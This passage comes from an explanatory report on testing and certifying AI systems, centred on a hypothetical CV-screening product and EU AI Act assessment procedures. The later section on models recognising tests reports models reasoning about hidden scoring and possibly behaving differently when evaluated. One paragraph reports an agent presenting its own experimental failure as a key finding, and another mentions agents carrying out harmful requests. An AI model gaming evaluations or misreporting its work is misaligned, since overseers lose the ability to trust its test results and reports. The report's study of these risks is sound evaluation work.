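| Filter firm's test | 900 | 100 | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| The model's forbidden texts in a year | 800 | 3,200 | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) |

If the integrator now improved its instructions until the model made no plain mentions, 1,600 texts would still get through, because the filter was already catching all the plain mentions. But the model's failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%, which would look like progress, and the filter's catch rate would fall to 50%, which would look like a new fault in the filter.

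If the integrator knows the model's 2% failure rate but has no evidence of how many of those failures the filter catches, the whole system's failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. It may be close to 2% if the filter firm rents the same language model, since a model that doesn't recognise a phrase as a comment on someone's family may both write it and approve it. The Ariane 5 rocket had a similar weakness in 1996. According to Leveson, its guidance system had a backup computer, but both computers received the same unexpected value and shut down, as their designers had intended.

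To get the right figure, the integrator has to run the model's own failures through the filter. It could have people read 10,000 unfiltered texts, which would take about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. They should find around 200 forbidden mentions, and the integrator could then count how many the filter catches. If the readers also overlook veiled mentions, the measured catch rate will be too high, so they need examples and time to discuss difficult cases.

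### Experiments with the same models inside larger systems

Researchers can measure how well a model's results carry over to a larger system by asking it the same questions on its own and inside that system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with six models from February 2026 and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

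Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. In the first, ReAct, the model could reason in several steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer before the original copy revised it. The third, map-reduce, split a question into smaller ones, had the model answer each separately, and combined the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers for each model alone and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

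| Model | Alone | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. A buyer who planned to use ReAct or the critic could have learned a good deal from the results for the model alone. Map-reduce also changed the ranking of the five models with complete results, moving Llama 4 from last to a narrow second. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

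Much of the loss with map-reduce may come from a mismatch between the scaffold and the question format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split them up. The model therefore answered the smaller questions without knowing the choices, although it saw them again at the final step. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras found that the format alone could change a score considerably. The models gave non-sycophantic answers to 34% of the sycophancy questions in multiple-choice form and 53% in open form. He scored the two forms differently and attributes the gap to measurement, not to a change in the models' underlying safety.

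The map-reduce result is therefore weak evidence that such systems behave less safely in general, but stronger evidence that a scaffold can remove part of a model's input unnoticed. That would be a fault in a CV system that scored each page separately. Gringras built his software mainly with Opus, one of the models he tested, but the average loss was still 5.6 points with Opus excluded. He concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

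AI agents can act, so they differ more from the models inside them than other AI systems do. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on office tasks in simulated workspaces, with and without two additions: "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work, and a general prompt. In one set-up, the agents completed at most 8% of their tasks without either addition and between 39% and 63% with both. Skills raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the general prompt counteracted the increase. With both additions, GPT-5.4 took unsafe actions in 7% of the safety tests, while Opus, which completed the most tasks, did so in 23%.

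Between 39% and 65% of the runs without additions ended within three steps. A low rate of unsafe actions in such runs would be weak evidence that the model is safe, since an agent that gives up before it finds the email program can't send a harmful email. An integrator that relied on such a result might see more unsafe actions after making the agent useful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* why a model's answers may not predict what an agent built on it does. A questionnaire might state that the model's company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation might receive a chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy and an email that mentions the replacement in passing. It can also take many small actions, see their results and keep notes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and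 Young cite earlier experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests, while agents built on the same models often carried them out. They call this evidence preliminary and consider the question open.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) goes further and treats an agent's safety as a property of the model together with its software and environment, which is close to Leveson's view. Some results from testing a model alone still carry over to the whole system. Two of Gringras's three scaffolds made little difference on average, and the two safest models kept their ranks in the document retrieval study described earlier. The integrator can reasonably use the model firm's results to choose which models to try, but it needs other evidence to show that its system meets a requirement.

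### How smart-card assessors reuse a chip's certificate

Security assessors have detailed rules for reusing evidence about a component. According to ECSO (2022), a European cybersecurity association, cloud systems, factories and cars are now so complex that they can be certified as a whole only by assembling certified parts. Smart cards are the most developed case. One company makes the chip, and another writes the payment or identity application that runs on it. A certified chip can carry many applications, and reusing its evaluation is meant to reduce work while keeping the same high level of confidence, according to *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

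The assessors work under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A laboratory first evaluates the chip, and a certification body certifies it. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card then uses the chip's certificate and a special report on the chip evaluation instead of repeating the work. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) contains the rules for this reuse. The chip must normally have at least the assurance level sought for the card.

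The card's laboratory then examines what the chip's evaluation couldn't cover. It checks that the security claims for the card are sound, that the application follows the chip maker's guidance, and that the two companies' delivery procedures are compatible. It also tests the finished card's functions and tries to break into it. Suppose the chip maker tells programmers to check a PIN twice, because a laser pulse can make the chip skip an instruction. If the application checks it only once, the chip's certificate is still correct, but a thief may be able to use the card.

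The rules also limit who sees sensitive information about the chip. The application's developer gets the chip's security claims, its guidance and its certification report, but only the card's laboratory and certification body get the more sensitive evaluation report. If the card's laboratory finds a weakness in the chip, it must tell the body that certified the chip, according to SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), a template for the sensitive report.

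The CV system's assessor could likewise review the model firm's detailed test results in confidence, and concentrate on whether the instructions, filter and settings respect the conditions behind those results. But several features of AI components make the reuse less reliable:

- The chip in a finished card stays the same, while a model firm can change a rented model between two requests.
- A chip has a few precisely stated security functions. A model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, so the integrator's instructions can change the very property that the model firm measured.
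- Chip makers can give programmers fairly complete guidance, but any list of assumptions for a model will have gaps.
- Smart-card laboratories share a catalogue of attacks and a method for rating them. Assessors of hiring systems have no comparable catalogue of the ways in which a model might treat applicants unfairly.

Even for chips, the evidence goes out of date. The card's laboratory must submit its results within 18 months of the chip report, and a major new kind of attack can lead to a reassessment sooner. If a product contains a chain of evaluated parts, the 18 months are counted from the oldest report. For a model with frequent updates, 18 months would be far too long.

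### Assurance cases

The integrator can't simply add up certificates, so it needs to set out its reasoning in a way others can check. Engineers in aviation, railways and other safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case, a structured document that contains a claim about the system, the evidence for it (test results, records and analyses), an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and any doubts, meaning reasons the claim might still be false.

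*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends assurance cases for AI because engineers often can't explain a model's inner workings well enough to prove that it is safe. They have to rely on tests, statistics and an argument that connects these to the safety claim. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to state the remaining risk in the assurance case and update the case when a model, its data or its operating conditions change. They also suggest that providers list the interactions they haven't yet tested.

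One branch of the case for the CV system would concern the 0.2% limit on forbidden mentions. It would argue that the system meets the limit because every text goes through the filter, the model makes forbidden mentions in at most 2% of texts, and the filter misses at most 10% of those (2% × 10% = 0.2%). Suppose the integrator drafts this branch after its readers have found 200 forbidden mentions, but before running them through the filter.

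| Supporting claim | Evidence so far | Doubt | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text goes through the filter | The software's design and a month of logs | Texts might bypass the filter when it is overloaded | Overload it and look for texts that get through |
| The model makes forbidden mentions in at most 2% of cases | Readers found 200 in 10,000 texts | Readers may have overlooked veiled mentions | Have other people reread a sample |
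| The filter catches at least 90% of this model's forbidden mentions | The filter firm's result of 95% | The firm tested mostly plain mentions | Run the 200 texts through the filter |

The filter catches 120 of the 200 texts, or 60%, so the last supporting claim is false and the branch fails. The integrator can also use the branch to see what to fix. To reach 90%, the filter must catch 3,600 of the 4,000 forbidden mentions a year. It already catches all 800 plain ones, so it must catch 2,800 of the 3,200 veiled ones, or 87.5%, up from 50% now.

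Critics object that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A team that has to argue that its system is acceptable may welcome the filter firm's 95% and dismiss a bad result as untypical. The format can make this worse, because a reviewer may check that every claim has some evidence beside it without asking whether that evidence could have counted against the claim. Leveson's slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* make a related criticism of safety work that concentrates on compliance instead of building safety into the system.

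Defenders of assurance cases can reply that people are biased with or without one, and that a written argument at least lets an outsider find the weak step. Someone reading only the test reports might never notice that the integrator had applied the filter firm's 95% to a different kind of text, but the table above makes this fairly easy to spot. In a good case, the team also includes the strongest doubts it can find and states in advance which results would defeat a claim.

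The reply is convincing only if someone tests the doubts. Before Mars Polar Lander reached Mars, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed ways the landing could fail, including a false touchdown signal. The contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were left with no concerns. A test engineer discovered the fault during work on the next lander, after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines' shutdown command follow anyway. An assessor of the CV system should therefore ask for the result of running the 200 texts through the filter rather than a description of how well the filter works. It would also help to have someone who doesn't need the system to pass look for such doubts.

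## Testing the assembled system

Some faults appear only when the whole system runs. For example, no test of the filter could have shown that the software rejects applicants whose CVs it can't read. The integrator has to run complete applications through the whole system and check the results.

Suppose the filter firm has since improved its filter. The integrator has promised that written reasons mentioning sex, age, family or health will reach a recruiter in no more than 0.2% of applications, or 400 a year, and now wants to show that it keeps this promise.

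### Choosing the cases

The simplest way to get realistic cases is to draw them at random from the 200,000 applications the supermarket chain received last year. A random sample of 3,000 will contain about 150 applications from any group that makes up 5% of the total, even if nobody thought to include that group. If the integrator's engineers wrote the CVs, they would probably leave out photographed pages, strange layouts and unusual job titles.

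A random sample contains few examples of misuse, so the tester needs a second set of cases that covers it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* calls for providers to declare the misuse they can reasonably foresee, and for a team organisationally separate from the developers to attack the system. In the CV example, an applicant might hide the words "recommend this candidate" in white text on a white page. A recruiter might upload applications for a pharmacist's job, which the assessment doesn't cover, or lower the cut-off score from 70 to 50 in a busy month.

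The tester should report results for the deliberately difficult CVs separately from those for the random sample. If 10 of 100 difficult CVs cause a failure, the failure rate in normal use is not 10%. Pooling these CVs with a random sample of 3,000 that caused no failures would give 10 in 3,100, or 0.32%, which estimates neither the failure rate in normal use nor the rate on difficult CVs.

### Reproducing the deployed configuration

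The test should use the versions and settings in the system description, including the cut-off score and the rule for blocked outputs. It should also include busy periods, because the system may never switch to its fallback model if the tester runs all the cases when traffic is low.

Published results often come from a different configuration than the deployed one, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models in a test of computer use. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI ran every model through the same generic software, without protections that users of its own products normally have, such as an automatic review of the model's actions. The model did even better with those protections.

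Changes to the test software can also change a score considerably. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI about a coding benchmark, describes a February 2026 upgrade to the program that runs the models, the test environment and the limits on how much text a model may use. Key models performed significantly better when Epoch AI retested them.

### Repeating the runs

A language model might give the same CV 68 points in one run and 72 in the next. Testers can remove some of this variation by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions. However, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* notes that these tests often fail to reproduce real conditions, where the load changes and many machines share the work.

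To check that a measured property such as the gap stays stable, the paper proposes a baseline run with everything held constant, then runs with controlled changes of the kind real use will bring. Because the integrator rents its model, it can't hold the hardware constant, so it has to declare which parts of the system it doesn't control.

Suppose the tester runs the same 5,000 pairs of CVs under several conditions to check the 3-point promise:

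| What the tester changes | Gap between women and men, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.0 |
| Random seed, over five runs | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Time of day, including the busiest hour | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Wording of the job advertisement | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Scanned CVs instead of text files | 3.9 |

The gap is stable except for scanned CVs, where it exceeds the limit. An average over all the runs would hide this, even though the system is meant to be used for applicants with scanned CVs.

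Individual decisions may change between runs even when the gap is stable. Suppose 10,000 applicants a year score so close to 70 that a second run would reverse the outcome. About as many would gain as lose, so the overall rates would hardly move, but each of these applicants' outcomes would depend partly on luck. The 3-point promise doesn't cover this. The two companies could limit the share of decisions that change between runs, or have a recruiter read every CV that scores close to 70.

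### What 3,000 cases can show

Suppose readers check the written reasons for 3,000 random applications and find no forbidden mentions. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

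If the system passes all 3,000 test cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit as the exact calculation. The system handles 200,000 applications a year, so a test without a single failure is compatible with up to 200 forbidden mentions a year. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 cases.

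The bound rises quickly if the readers find any failures.

| Failures in 3,000 cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 320 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 420 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 520 |

With three failures, the observed rate is half the 0.2% limit, but the upper bound is above the limit. If the companies have agreed that the upper bound must meet the limit, the system passes only if it has at most one failure. This is hard on the integrator, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass only about one time in five.

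With 12,000 cases, the rule would allow 15 failures, and the same system would pass 84% of the time. The readers would need 100 hours at 30 seconds per text. The companies have to fix the number of cases in advance, because the bound no longer holds if the integrator may stop as soon as the results look good.

### When the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but they are often related. Suppose the tester creates 3,000 cases by submitting 100 CVs for 30 jobs each. If forbidden mentions depend almost entirely on the CV, for example on whether the applicant explains a career break, the test has little more than 100 independent cases. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 6,000 applications a year.

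The dependence is usually partial. Survey statisticians estimate its effect by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results within a group are. With 30 cases per CV and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 3,000 cases are then equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 0.7%. Results from running the same CV several times are also dependent.

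The sample may also differ from the applications the system will receive. Suppose the supermarket chain has introduced a phone app since last year, and 5% of applicants, or 10,000 a year, now use it. The app asks when they can work, and many mention their children in reply. If 4% of these applications produce a forbidden mention that reaches a recruiter, those 400 a year use up the entire limit. The integrator could test all of last year's applications without discovering this.

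Readers who grade the texts sometimes miss forbidden mentions or object to harmless texts. If they notice only half of the forbidden mentions, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If they object to one harmless text in 1,000, a perfect system will appear to have three failures on average and will fail the test about four times in five. To measure how many mentions the readers miss, the tester can plant 100 known examples among the other texts. To catch mistaken objections, a second reader can check every text that the first one marks as a failure.

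### Failures too rare to test for

Testing can feasibly show whether the system meets the 0.2% limit, but some failures, such as sending one applicant's medical history to another, would be unacceptable even once in several years. To show that such a failure happens in fewer than one in a million applications, the integrator would need about 3 million cases without one. That is 15 years of applications, and the readers would need 25,000 hours to check them at 30 seconds each.

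Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

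Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real life. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. The CV system partly fits this exception, because it can process years of applications much faster than they arrive. But the tester must also check whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

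Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has only a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. If the observer counts applications instead of hours, 3,000 successes give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also succeed. The chance of a year without a failure is 3,000 divided by 203,000, or about 1.5%.

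An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the system could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 hours. She essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before the test begins.

Evidence about how a company develops its software can only partly justify the belief that a system meets a very demanding target. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). An integrator whose last four systems all met the target would have a five-in-six chance of meeting it with the next one, assuming that system resembled the others. Mathematical proofs are also limited, but for a different reason. They apply to a formal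 description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Other writers have since said that the two researchers set fixed numerical limits on what anyone can demonstrate. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied that they had set no such limits, because what can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made much longer tests practical, so it mattered more whether the test software and the method of judging the answers were trustworthy. For instance, the integrator could have a language model grade 3 million texts, but the result would be weak evidence if that model overlooked the same veiled mentions as the filter.

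For very serious failures, changing the design is often better than testing for longer. If the software that writes to an applicant has no access to anyone else's file, the model can't put another person's medical history in the message. An assessor can inspect that restriction and try to get around it. If no such design is possible, the employer has to accept less confidence, relax the requirement or do without the system.

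### Whether the test measures what the requirement means

A large, well-run test can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the integrator promises that its system will recommend suitable applicants, and finds that the system agrees with recruiters' past decisions in 92% of cases. If the recruiters favoured men, the system may have scored well partly by copying their bias, and a system that corrected it would score lower. A better test would compare the system's recommendations with those of experienced managers who judge a sample of CVs against the requirements of the job, without seeing names or earlier decisions.

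The test for the 3-point promise could have a similar gap. If the tester changes only the first names, she will not find out whether the system marks down applicants who mention maternity leave or a women's football team.

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that Epoch AI runs, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem and writes a fix, which then passes or fails automatic tests. A score of 60% does not mean that the model can solve 60% of real software problems, although people often read it that way.

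METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the automatic tests with the judgement of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

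METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%, so their judgments were an imperfect reference too. After adjusting for this, METR found that the automatic pass rate was still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate. METR doesn't treat this difference as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and no feedback.

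The automatic tests also rejected good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test accepted a fix only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty.

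OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which the models must have seen in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". The benchmark also concentrates on simple repairs in familiar projects, as Brand and Denain describe in a review for Epoch AI, and better tests would not have solved that problem.

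Other benchmarks may have similar faults. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

Even an index that combines many benchmarks may not show a buyer how much two models differ at real work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on one such index, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither model met the standard on any task.

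*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that in an earlier round with older models, an average of 65% meant that the work met 65% of the items on a checklist. A manager would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report can score well on a checklist even if its main conclusion is wrong, so a requirement should state which items every case must meet.

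The choice of tasks also affects how models rank. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. That ranking may be right for those tasks, but the integrator still needs a test made of job applications, because a model that writes good legal memos may be poor at comparing applicants for a forklift driving job.

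### Testing recruiters together with the system

Recruiters are part of the CV system, so the test should include them. The AI Act requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and warns that they may rely too much on its output. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* suggests that standards could require screens that let operators see the main reasons for a result, override it and record their decision. An assessor can quickly check these features, but she has to watch recruiters use the system to find out whether they correct its mistakes.

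She could collect old applications that a panel has already judged, including some that the system got wrong, and divide them among the recruiters. Half would see the system's scores and reasons, and the other half only the CVs. She needs many recruiters, because 2,000 decisions by four people depend heavily on the habits of those four.

Suppose 5,000 of the system's 50,000 recommendations a year are for unsuitable applicants. Recruiters turn down 80% of unsuitable applicants when they see only the CVs, but only 45% when they also see a high score and a fluent explanation, so 2,750 get through. An integrator who used the 80% rate would expect only 1,000 to get through, and would be making the same error as with the filter, applying a rate from one setting to another.

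Recruiters can also introduce mistakes. If they turn down 4% of the 45,000 suitable applicants, 1,800 people lose an interview that the system had recommended. The recruiters then correct 2,250 mistakes and add 1,800. Their review may still be worthwhile, but the employer should know both numbers, especially since losing an interview probably matters more to an applicant than an unnecessary interview does to the employer.

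Recruiters' decisions can also change the gap between men and women. Suppose the system recommends 25% of women and 24% of men, and recruiters then reject 30% of the recommended women and 10% of the recommended men. The final rates are 17.5% for women and 21.6% for men. The system's recommendations are within the promised 3-point limit, but women end up about 4 points behind. The test should therefore measure the gap before and after the recruiters' decisions.

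Because recruiters check only one in ten rejected CVs, even excellent recruiters can't catch most of the system's wrongful rejections. If the system rejects 6,000 suitable people a year, recruiters will read about 600 of their CVs and never see the other 5,400. With the same effort, they could read the 15,000 or so rejected CVs with the highest scores and would probably find more mistakes. But a random check is better for estimating the total number of mistakes, so the employer might divide the reading between the two methods.

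Test conditions should resemble those of a working day. The 40 recruiters read about eight CVs each on an average day, but about 24 when the system handles its maximum of 3,000 applications. A test with only eight CVs each could make them look more careful than they are under pressure. They may also take more care because they know someone is watching, so the assessor should compare how often they override the system in the test with records from their normal work.

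### When a model recognises a test

The model may also behave differently during a test. Evidence from 2026 indicates that capable models may recognise a test or act on how it will be scored. In OpenAI's audit, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote while solving a problem that "Hidden tests will check new behavior", and recalled a detail that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. This shows that the model was reasoning about the scoring, but not that it would do worse work for a real customer.

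Testers can block some shortcuts. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each software project so models can't look up the human solution. It is harder to prevent a model from recognising that a case is artificial.

All the calculations above assume that the system treats a test case like an identical case in real use. If it doesn't, a larger sample won't help. Suppose the model avoids forbidden mentions when a CV looks invented but makes them for 1% of real CVs. The tester could run 3,000 or 3 million invented CVs without a failure, and the upper bound would apply only to invented CVs. A developer could produce this pattern by accident, without any attempt by the model to deceive, by training it on many standard bias tests.

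The tester can reduce this risk by using copies of real applications, sending them through the normal interface and removing labels such as "test applicant 17". She should also keep the scoring rules out of anything the model reads. She can then compare the test results with live use as a further check. Suppose readers find two forbidden mentions in the 3,000 test cases but 14 in 3,000 live applications. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

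The difference could still have an ordinary cause, such as the new phone app. To find out, the tester can run the same 3,000 live applications again in the test environment. If about 14 fail, the original sample probably lacked applications of this kind. If only one or two fail, something about the test environment is changing the system's behaviour, and the integrator shouldn't rely on the original result until it knows the cause.

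## Choosing the assessor and issuing the finding

Someone has to judge whether the test results are good enough and sign a statement based on them. The integrator, the employer or an outside assessor could do this. They differ in what they can see and in how much they want to find a fault.

The integrator knows the system best. It can search its own logs, repeat a test the same afternoon and ask an engineer why she worded an instruction as she did. But it loses money if the system fails the assessment. Suppose the readers find 16 forbidden mentions in 12,000 applications, one more than the agreed rule allows. The integrator might reread the 16 texts and decide that one is harmless. It could be right, but if the readers had found 15, it probably would not have searched for mentions they had missed.

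The employer has less reason to pass a bad product, and it has access to the applicants' records and the recruiters. However, it may employ nobody who can test a language model, and its interests differ from those of the applicants. With 200,000 applications a year, it hardly notices when the system rejects a good candidate, but that candidate loses a job. If 20 employers each audit the product, the integrator also has to answer much the same questions 20 times.

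An independent assessor can write one report for all 20 and does not need the system herself. But she starts out knowing less than the integrator, who usually chooses and pays her. The parties can also divide the work. For example, the integrator could check that the software deletes photographs while an outside assessor repeats the test with paired CVs.

### Internal control under the AI Act

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The Act calls this procedure internal control and describes it in Annex VI. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains the steps in a guide for companies:

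1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

In the CV example, the third step should reveal the undocumented fallback model. The second step could involve little more than reading, because Annex VI mentions examining information but not running new tests. AESIA advises providers to use trials and system tests where a requirement calls for them, and to record what they did.

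The integrator then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which AESIA describes as an indicator of conformity, not a test of it. Authorities can ask for the records later, but nobody outside the company has to see the results before the product goes on sale.

Recruitment systems are assessed through internal control even if no harmonised standard exists for the requirements. The integrator may therefore choose its own measure of accuracy, set the threshold and decide whether it has met it. The European Commission can move listed uses to the stricter procedure, but must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough outside assessors.

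### Assessment by a notified body

The stricter procedure, in Annex VII, applies mainly to biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A provider of such a system may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. With most of the standards still unfinished, providers would currently need a notified body. The procedure runs as follows:

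1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another.
2. The body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used for training and testing, if necessary through a remote connection.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
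5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
7. Afterwards, it audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again.

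The fifth step is difficult when several companies supply the parts. A provider that rents its model has no parameters to hand over, so it would have to secure access for the notified body in its written agreement with the model firm. The firm could object on trade secret grounds, as it does when customers ask for evidence, and the Act makes this access subject to trade secret law.

The procedure may also be slow. AESIA reports that assessments of medical devices in Spain used to take about 6 to 12 months and now take up to 18.

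AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the product law. The European Union's July 2026 amendments added an assessment of the AI quality management system to that procedure. They also clarified that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers rely on standards instead of using a notified body, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

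Notified bodies that already assess such products may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their existing notification covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But the obligations for these products start only on 2 August 2028, about six months after the 18 months end. The 18-month limit appears in the recitals, while the amended article gives only the application deadline, so it is unclear whether a body could continue assessing while it waits for a decision.

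The amendments also cover companies that supply both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is generally responsible for it. The Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf, and the provider pays for the assessment.

### Accreditation and the shortage of assessors

Someone also needs to check the assessor's competence. Accreditation bodies do this by reviewing an assessment body's procedures, examining its staff's qualifications and watching them work. They grant accreditation for a stated scope and return regularly to check that the body still deserves it.

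What an assessor is approved to assess matters more than its brand. In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited the testing company DEKRA for three kinds of biometric AI: remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes the company as "the first laboratory accredited under the EU AI Act". Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that it is the first organisation officially authorised to assess such systems, but an accredited company doesn't become a notified body until a member state designates it. The accreditation also doesn't show that DEKRA can assess hiring software. Under the amended Act, each designation specifies what the body may assess, using the codes for types of AI system listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV*.

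Member states appear to have designated few bodies under the Act so far, if any. Each state needs a notifying authority before it can designate anyone. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had named both this authority and a market surveillance authority, 12 had taken partial steps, and six had named neither. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might be able to start in early 2027. Its members would benefit from a simpler process, but they have recent experience with a similar one. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that they had already warned that a shortage of bodies could "massively hinder" AI regulation.

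ISO/IEC 42006 is the standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, on matters such as auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit should take. An accredited certifier should therefore be able to recognize a sound process for approving model releases, but won't necessarily know how to test a hiring system for bias.

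prEN 18285, the draft European standard on conformity assessment, will give some guidance to assessors of the AI systems themselves. According to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), it includes the types of evidence needed for each legal requirement, advice on sampling and audit depth, and report templates. VDE sells advice on such assessments.

### Four levels of assurance

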